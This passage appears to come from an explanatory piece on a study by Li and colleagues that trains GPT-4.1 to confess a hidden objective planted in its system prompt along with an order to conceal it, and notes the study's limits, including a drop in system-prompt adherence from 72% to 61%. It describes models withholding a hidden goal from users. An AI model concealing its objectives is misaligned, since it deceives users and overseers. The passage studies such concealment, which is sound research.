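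The experiment tests whether a model withholds what it could say, not whether it can access a learned criterion. The objective was in the system prompt, like the lizard rule in the earlier example, so the model could have copied it from there. Li and colleagues warn that the method might not work for objectives learned in training, which a model may pursue without being able to describe.

The training may have made the model less obedient as well as more honest. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt 72% of the time before the training and 61% after it. The order to keep the secret was in the system prompt, so some of the confessions could come from this change, although Li and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause. Planting the objective by fine-tuning and leaving out the order to hide it would remove both problems.
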